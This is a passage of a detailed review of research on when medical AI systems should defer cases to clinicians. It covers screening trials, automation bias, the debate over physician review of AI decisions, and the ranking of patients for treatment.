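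All six confidence intervals include the range from 0.836 to 0.850. This overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because every strategy was tested on the same X-rays, and a direct comparison on the same cases can detect smaller differences. One such comparison found the model alone significantly more accurate than the physicians. Deferral by the model was also more accurate than eight of the nine individual physicians, significantly so for three of them. Its 2.2-point advantage over the model alone is less certain, since it amounts to about nine of the 414 X-rays.

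The model decided 79% of the cases, but it would probably cut the time physicians spend on the X-rays by less than that. Farzaneh and colleagues note that physicians would often still look at the X-rays for other reasons, such as checking the position of a breathing tube.

### Deferring fewer patients

A confidence threshold is only as good as the model's measure of its own uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) tries to improve that measure by training 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points. A second network receives the 50 probabilities and two measures of how uncertain they are, then either gives a diagnosis or defers. The comparison method uses the same loss, adapted from Mozannar and Sontag, but without the measures of uncertainty.

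The table shows how many patients each method deferred to reach the same F1 score on the rest. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in the HiL-Bench score for asking questions.

| Diagnosis | F1 score | Deferred without uncertainty measures | Deferred with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
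| Any other serious condition | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |

The first row shows a large improvement, since the hospital's doctors would see about half as many patients for the same accuracy on the rest. The second row is harder to interpret because equal F1 scores there do not mean equally good diagnoses. Among the patients each method kept, the older one found 42% of the collapsed lungs and the new one found 85%. With a recall of 42%, the usual F1 score cannot exceed 0.59, so Liu and colleagues must have calculated it differently for this task.

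Liu and colleagues had no records of individual doctors' answers, so despite its name, their method learns nothing about the doctors. It gives every handover the same penalty, as Chow did. When they estimated performance for all patients, they assumed that doctors would diagnose every deferred patient correctly. Their results therefore show that the model can select patients it diagnoses well, but not how accurate the hospital's diagnoses would be overall.

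### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides when to defer to a clinician. CoDoC receives only the confidence score from a finished diagnostic model, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that the hospital isn't allowed to modify. It learns from past cases, each with the model's score, the clinician's recorded decision and a diagnosis confirmed by a biopsy or laboratory test. At each score, it estimates how often the clinician and the model are right, separately for ill and healthy patients, and it defers where the clinician does better.

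Suppose the model reports cancer at scores above 0.5. It clears every woman who scores about 0.45, so it misses all the cancers in that group but raises no false alarms. If radiologists would catch 60% of those cancers and wrongly recall 5% of the healthy women, deferring the group to them raises sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system identifies) but lowers specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight the operator gives sensitivity relative to specificity.

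When the records contain few cancers, many different ranges of scores fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that no single case determines where a range ends. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets but improved results on new patients when data were scarce.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. British screening uses double reading, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. This process found 67.6% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and cleared 96.1% of the healthy women (its specificity). When CoDoC deferred to the same process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. A different setting raised sensitivity to 71.0%, with a specificity of 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count that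 specificity as no worse because it is within a margin of five points. By a rough calculation, this setting finds 14 more cancers than double reading but raises about 250 more false alarms.

At a New York hospital, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of readings. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 examinations with cancer, so one more miss would have lowered it by about three points.

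The tuberculosis results also show when deferral can't help. Five commercial models and a group of radiologists read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC increased the specificity of three of the models by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, with a radiologist reading between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. It did not improve the two best models. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test cases and choose up to ten ranges of scores for deferral, it hardly improved on those two models. The radiologists may still have been right on some X-rays that the models got wrong, but the models' confidence scores did not show which ones.

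All of these results come from replaying recorded decisions. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, and Dvijotham and colleagues say studies in real practice must confirm the benefit.

### Tests with doctors and simulated patients

In most reader studies, a person still makes every decision. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a randomised study of 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar presented. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. When the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, errors fell by ten percentage points. This led to a proposal to show the AI's output depending on how confident the radiologist and the AI are. The proposal agrees with the lung-injury results, but it would work only when radiologists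 recognise their own uncertainty.

Google's guardrailed AMIE, a medical chatbot from 2025, asks patients about their symptoms but may not give them individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a primary-care physician reviews before the patient receives them. Google compared it with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians working under the same restriction, using text conversations with actors in 60 scenarios. The chatbot took better histories and wrote better drafts, and the decisions after review were also better. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who don't normally have to withhold advice. And since a physician reviews every case, the chatbot never has to judge which patients it could safely advise by itself.

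### Breast screening with every scan still read

Breast screening has produced much larger studies with real patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed a warning and prompted a second look. It showed no prediction for the remaining mammograms.

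PRAIM tested decision support, although Eisemann and colleagues describe the approach as "decision referral", a term close to deferral. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, including those the AI had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without. The safety net led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group. The software therefore helped most visibly by prompting radiologists to reconsider confident decisions, which is almost the opposite of handing them its own uncertain cases.

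The finding that recalls did not rise with AI depends on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for mammograms already tagged as normal. They switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The researchers therefore had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data. Before the reweighting, recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without it, and the increase in cancers detected was smaller, from 6.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. The reweighting seems reasonable and held up under many checks.

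Finding more cancers is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated true deferral by treating every normal tag as final. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would have stayed 16.7% higher than without AI. However, the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among mammograms tagged as normal would have been missed.

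### Trials that reduce the number of readers

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of these marks from that of changing the number of readers.

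Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened (338 of 53,043), compared with 5.0 per 1,000 (262 of 52,872) without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. In an interim analysis, recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are a better test than cancers found at screening, because finding more harmless tumours does not reduce them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI (80.5%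 sensitivity) and 262 of 355 without it (73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. It is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. But a person still read every one, so it doesn't show that radiologists can safely leave the low-risk mammograms to the AI.

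A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested that further step. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied two strategies in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the system labelled low-risk examinations normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. This is deferral in the strict sense, although the system used only its own estimate of risk and had learned nothing about the radiologists.

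Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the reading workload fell by 63.6%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance. Because cancers and recalls rose in nearly the same proportion, a recalled woman was about as likely to have cancer under either strategy. Allegretto also reports this in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists can't find more cancers just by leaving some mammograms unread, so the improvement must have come from how they read the rest, probably with help from the AI's marks.

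The table compares the three studies. In each pair of figures, the result with AI comes first.

| Study | Who reads a low-risk mammogram in the AI arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 | No direct measurement |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 6.4 and 5.0 | 22 and 20 per 1,000 (interim) | 44% lower |
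| Córdoba | Nobody | 7.3 and 6.3 | 14.8% higher | 63.6% lower |

Recalls rose in Córdoba but fell by 15% in the German simulation. The two programmes used different software and rules, which may explain the difference. But the simulation also assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining mammograms exactly as before. Radiologists who know that the AI has removed the easy cases might well recall more women. The increase in Córdoba occurred only with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, neither recalls nor detection changed much.

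*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations. Leaving the low-risk ones to the AI would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A programme could accept that loss if AI support found more than enough other cancers to make up for it, as it apparently did in Córdoba.

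A much larger British trial, EDITH, is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that it involves 700,000 women at 30 sites. One person will still read each mammogram, so the design is closer to MASAI's than to Córdoba's. In its response, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists warns that the tool won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

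### Systems already in use

Some screening programmes adopted AI without waiting for these results. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several in Sweden and Denmark already use it, mainly because they lack staff. But using AI in screening doesn't necessarily mean that any mammogram goes unread.

ChestLink, an X-ray program that signs off normal images and passes on the rest, is a clearer example of a product that acts alone on some patients. Vasilev and colleagues reviewed studies of such programs and found that the AI could decide 42.3% of X-rays on average, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million. The programs' average sensitivity was 97.8%, compared with estimates of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, but the radiologists' figures come from other studies with different patients and diseases. None of this evidence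 is from a randomised comparison of patients whose X-rays a radiologist did and did not read.

### New hospitals, confident errors and rare groups

A deferral threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another, because a different scanner or patient group can shift all of the model's scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored British mammograms and found a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the system then ran at 12 sites without affecting care, its scores had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the thresholds. If a hospital doesn't notice such a shift, the model could defer far more cases than staff can read, or decide cases it should hand over.

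CoDoC can adapt to a new site if the hospital has local records. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography model on an American population it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. They then retrained only the deferral rule, using 8,783 local examinations. The combined system's specificity was 3.2 points higher than the local radiologists', with similar sensitivity and 55% fewer readings. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it had not been trained on.

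Retraining the threshold can't catch errors that the model makes with full confidence. In both of Liu and colleagues' X-ray tasks, all 50 networks agreed on every patient's diagnosis, although a single network was often wrong. A rule that defers when the networks disagree would have deferred nobody. The second network still found many of the errors because it used the exact probabilities and had learned from cases with known diagnoses. But the researchers had removed patients from its training data until ill and healthy ones were about equally common, so its error and deferral rates may be quite different in an ordinary hospital.

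In PRAIM, the AI rarely made confident errors. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms it had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. The true number is probably higher, because this count omits any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

An overall average can also hide poor results for small groups of patients. In the British mammography data, the model had a much lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC was not given patients' ages, but it deferred more of these women's cases because their scores tended to fall in the uncertain range. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though it did not surpass the reader's. Deferral would not protect a group in this way if the model's wrong scores for them looked confident, and the problem could go unnoticed for a long time. The lung-injury study included only 14 Black patients, three of whom had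 the condition, so Farzaneh and colleagues could not establish whether deferral worked equally well for them.

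## What do people do with the cases they are given?

Most deferral methods, including CoDoC and the simulations with lung-injury X-rays, assume that a person who receives a case decides it as they would have without the AI system. But a doctor who receives a case this way knows that the system deferred it, and that knowledge could change the diagnosis.

### When the AI declines to answer

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. Several physicians had reviewed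 each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of a model's predictions or only some. The model had made 135 predictions, one for each of three conditions in 45 patients, and the researchers picked out 28 on which it was right only 10% of the time. One group saw these 28 predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, alongside the model's better predictions about the same patient. Clinicians in the second group had to confirm that they understood the message contained no opinion about the patient before they could continue.

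The table gives the results for the conditions with bad predictions.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions that clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, and the remaining gap between 66% and 64% could be due to chance. But the kinds of errors changed, with missed diagnoses rising from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%, and missed treatments rising by 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

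False diagnoses fell by about as much as missed ones rose. So the clinicians could probably still tell ill patients from healthy ones as well as before, but wanted more evidence before making a diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. The conditions for which the AI showed a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. A third suggestion is that clinicians found these cases harder and reasoned more slowly, which some research links to diagnostic errors, but this doesn't explain why missed diagnoses rose while false ones fell.

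How much this matters depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is. If half of 100 such conditions are present, the rates in the table imply that clinicians make 33 errors without AI, 43.5 with the bad predictions and 33.5 when the system withholds them. If all errors are equally bad, withholding the predictions undoes nearly all the harm they cause. If a missed diagnosis counts five times as much as a false one, the weighted totals are 111, 131.5 and 125.5, and withholding undoes less than a third of the harm.

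A two-point loss of accuracy on the cases people are given would reduce the gains in the earlier simulations but not eliminate them. In the lung-injury study, where the model handed over about a fifth of the X-rays, the gain from deferral would fall from 2.1 percentage points to 1.7. But the experiment was an online survey, and the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose which predictions to withhold. A real system would withhold some good predictions and show some bad ones.

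In other arrangements, a handover may make people more inclined to diagnose, as the rise in recalls in the Córdoba trial suggests. It is therefore safest to estimate q, the person's chance of being right, from decisions people make after a handover, with the same software and message.

### Automation bias and automation neglect

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when it is wrong, explains the fall from 66% to 56% when clinicians saw the bad predictions. The fall seemed larger among physician assistants and nurse practitioners (from 72% to 51%), who have less medical training, than among physicians (from 65% to 59%), but the study was too small to test the difference. In an interview with Michigan Law, the legal scholar Nicholson Price says clinicians often miss AI errors because checking takes time they don't have. People also come to rely on a machine that usually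 does a good job.

Automation neglect is the opposite error, in which people give good advice too little weight. In the study of 227 radiologists that Ramesh and colleagues summarise, AI help brought no average improvement, although the AI alone outperformed most of the radiologists. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI then provides independent evidence that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds should rise to 12 to 3, or 80%. A radiologist who moves only to 50% disregards most of that evidence.

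The same group of people can make both errors, and the effects can cancel out. In the experiment with 259 clinicians, the model's other 107 predictions were 91% accurate. Seeing them raised the clinicians' accuracy on those conditions from 80% to 85%, still less than they would have achieved by copying the model. The bad predictions lowered accuracy by ten points. If one prediction in three had been bad, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

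About one in five predictions was bad. By a rough calculation, showing every prediction raised clinicians' accuracy over all conditions from 77% to 79%, and withholding the bad ones raised it to 81%. Abstention therefore helped overall, even though it led clinicians to miss more of the conditions whose predictions were withheld.

### Pooled evidence on teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Values around 0.2 count as small and those around 0.5 as medium.

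| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an earlier set of experiments that used the same type of participant and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when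 to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to team performance.

These results are weaker evidence about deferral than they may seem, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is decision support. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

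Clinical studies show a similar pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 of them and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a team rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more from seeing the AI's output together with the case than from working in sequence. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with language models did not consistently beat the models alone, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

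*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from human-AI teams. This needn't contradict the other reviews, because a team can do better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone. Most of the 140 studies measured short-term performance on a task, so they don't show whether patients did better.

### A trial in which collaboration helped

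How people and AI work together can make a large difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The AI made its own assessment, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised both assessments. One group consulted the AI first. The other answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

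Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 90%, or 87% after statistical adjustment for differences between cases. The gap between the AI and the physicians who used it could be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that physicians improved on the AI's answers. The 19-point marking scheme also included credit for sound reasoning and sensible next steps, so a score of 85% does not mean that 85% of diagnoses were correct.

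An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. The new instructions may explain the improvement, but participants' greater experience with AI may also explain it. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

Consulting the AI could also do harm. Among physicians who consulted it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. The AI's opinion was also less independent when it had already received the physician's answer. In a sample of such cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. This happened even though it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. Withholding the physician's answer until the AI has given its own would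 be more reliable.

### The dispute over physician review

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal JAMA, argues that requiring physicians to check an AI's decisions could harm patients if physician-AI teams do worse than AI alone on tasks where the AI is better. Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone is likely to surpass both physicians and physician-AI teams at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

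A short calculation gives the argument its force. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the physician wrongly overturns. Review raises accuracy only when

(1 − a) × r > a × w, which is the same as r/w > a/(1 − a).

If the AI is right 75% of the time, a physician improves on its accuracy only by correcting its errors at more than three times the rate at which they overturn its correct answers. The ratio must exceed nine if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. It rises because a more accurate AI leaves the physician fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overturn.

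By a rough estimate from the figures of Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw every prediction corrected about 52% of the wrong ones and overturned about 12% of the right ones. At these rates, reviewers would improve the results of a model that is right 75% of the time, as this one was, but would make them worse once a model's accuracy passed about 80%. This assumes that both rates stay the same as models improve, but the remaining errors could be harder to spot, and clinicians might overturn fewer answers from a model they trust.

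The JAMA article's evidence that AI has reached this point is mixed. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the article cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of these cases. In a randomised trial, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Emanuel and colleagues also cite algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithms even when told they are more accurate, which is strongest among experts. They expect physicians' skills to decline.

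But epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the data come from written or simulated cases, where nobody has to get the facts from a frightened or confused patient. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The article itself makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Most of the studies also used outdated models, but this seems a weaker objection because newer models are stronger.

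John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, gave a different reply in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. This is a fair objection to replacing physicians altogether, but a less convincing defence of having them check every diagnosis, the practice the JAMA article criticises.

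The article's case against universal review is compatible with deferral. In the lung-injury simulation, handing uncertain X-rays to physicians raised accuracy even though the model was more accurate than physicians overall. An AI can be more accurate on average and still be less accurate on cases that it can identify. If physicians decide only those cases, they cannot overturn its correct answers on the rest.

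#### Who is responsible for the AI's errors?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, also doubt that clinicians can reliably catch AI errors, but their concern is who bears the consequences. In their example from the BMJ, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, and an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. To override it, the doctor must document and justify the decision, and if the tool was right, the patient is harmed and the doctor may be liable for the delay. The doctor therefore has a strong personal reason to agree with the AI.

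Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and often can't see how the system reached its answer. The results above support part of their case, since wrong predictions raised false diagnoses from 27% to 43%. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in The Lancet, adds that a reviewer may not detect harms to particular groups of patients. Someone who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern.

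One response is to improve the review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a proposal under which clinicians must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) presents Price's proposal that hospitals give clinicians clear and limited roles for now, and that regulators in the longer term evaluate AI as a tool that must work without constant supervision. The later change would put more of the burden of proof on developers, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues also seem to want.

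#### The case for physicians' authority

Professional bodies still want physicians to make the final decision. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and to have final authority over them, before they affect care. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* similarly opposes using AI in place of physician review in insurance coverage decisions.

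The best argument for this position is that patients need someone who is answerable for their care, can consider their circumstances and values, and can act when the software fails. This argument doesn't depend on physicians being more accurate. The World Medical Association also wants patients to be able to refuse AI where feasible and ask for a purely human assessment, which is a reason to hand over a case whatever p and q are.

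Authority alone does not give a physician time to use it. The World Medical Association recognises part of this problem and wants developers, hospitals and physicians to share liability in proportion to their roles, but it also places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment on the physician. Its statement allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that a physician reviews every output. ChestLink would satisfy the principle of independent work but not the principle of physician review, because it signs off normal X-rays by itself.

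### Choosing what to show

If a person must make every decision, the system can still choose when to give advice. The selective disclosure policy of Giacchetta and colleagues does this by estimating the value of information for each case:

value = (person's chance of error without the advice) − (person's chance of error with it).

If advice lowers the chance of error from 30% to 10%, its value is 0.20. If it raises the chance from 10% to 25%, its value is −0.15, and the system should withhold it. When the system can show advice on only some cases, it should choose those with the highest positive values. The estimates of these values come from data in which one person decided each case with the advice and another decided it without.

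A threshold on the model's confidence can't replace this calculation, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases. People sorting legitimate from fraudulent emails were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Under the learned policy, which showed advice on at most 30% of the emails, they were right 81% of the time. Showing advice on the most uncertain cases never did better than showing none.

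Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 people. The policy chose when to show advice to some participants, and others chose for themselves. The policy led to higher accuracy on distorted photographs (80% compared with 77%), but there was no significant difference on emails (82% and 83%). Automation neglect may be part of the reason. Participants followed the advice on emails 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but only 85% when it appeared unrequested. If they had always followed the advice the policy showed them, their accuracy would have been 85%.

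None of the tasks were medical. The method also has the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found, because the data on decisions without advice came from people who had no AI at all. Someone who knows that the system sometimes gives advice may read meaning into the absence of advice. Designers could correct for this by collecting those decisions from people who know that the system has withheld its advice.

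### Granting authority one action at a time

Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposes five levels of autonomy, whereas people debating physician review often treat autonomy as all or nothing. Each level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The table gives illustrative examples for a system that helps manage insulin.

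| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the patient's blood-sugar readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which takes effect once a clinician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within set limits without asking each time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the dose over months and adjusts its own plan |

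The most important changes in this scheme come at A2 and A3. An A2 system prepares actions that a computer can carry out, so a clinician must give explicit and informed approval for each patient. An A3 system no longer needs that approval. ChestLink probably operates at A3 when it signs off a normal X-ray and at A1 when it marks suspicious findings for a radiologist.

For each action, a hospital would record what the system may do and under what conditions, in a document modelled on the scope of practice that limits what a health worker may do. A second document, the safety case, would set out the local evidence for granting that authority and the risks that remain. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would withdraw the authority or move the action down a level. Together, these rules would work like a deferral rule for whole categories of action, with people setting the threshold.

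Liu does not treat higher levels as a goal, and A1 or A2 may remain the right choice for many actions. But the worries about clinician review apply most directly to A2, because a busy doctor can approve an order without checking it. The proposal is a conceptual framework that includes controls intended to make review effective. Liu leaves it to independent evaluators to find out whether people would classify the same system the same way, how much work the scheme would create and whether it would improve care.

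## What should clinicians decide when patients are ranked for treatment?

Treatment prioritisation means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when a health service can't treat everyone at once. Any ranking depends on forecasts, such as who will deteriorate while waiting and who will benefit most from treatment. It also depends on value judgments about how much benefit, need and time already spent waiting should count. Records of past patients can show whether a model or a clinician forecasts better, but not how much a year of waiting should count against a year of life gained.

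### Forecasts and value judgments

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients. Maria would gain 10 years of life from a transplant and has waited one year. Tom would gain six years and has waited four. Let w be the number of years of life gained that count as much as one year of waiting. Maria's score is 10 + w and Tom's is 6 + 4w, so Tom comes first if

6 + 4w > 10 + w, which is the same as w > 4/3.

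A better forecast can change the ranking. If Tom would actually gain eight years, he comes first whenever w is above 2/3. But two doctors who agree on every prognosis can still disagree about w, because w is not a forecast.

For the forecasts, comparing p and q (the chances that the model and the person are right) works as it does in diagnosis. Epocrates summarises a 2025 study in which triage nurses and a model predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, and combining their predictions did no better than the model alone. On these figures, the model should make this forecast. But because the model predicts what the hospital will do, its forecast reflects doctors' admission habits as well as how ill the patients are.

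The same fact can affect both the forecast and the value judgment in a ranking. For example, a 70-year-old may be less likely than a 30-year-old to survive a major operation, and someone may also believe that the 30-year-old has a stronger claim to treatment because they have lived less of their life. If a score deducts points for age on top of a forecast that already accounts for it, age counts twice, which is defensible only if someone has decided that youth matters in itself.

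Clinicians can contribute to a ranking by choosing its criteria and weights, supplying facts the model lacks, and overriding the ranking for individual patients.

### Choosing criteria and weights

Australian public hospitals sort patients waiting for elective surgery into three categories, with recommended maximum waits of 30, 90 and 365 days. The treating clinician chooses the category, largely from experience, so similar patients can end up in different ones. In a practice known as category creeping, some clinicians also choose a more urgent category than a patient's condition warrants because they fear the patient will otherwise wait too long.

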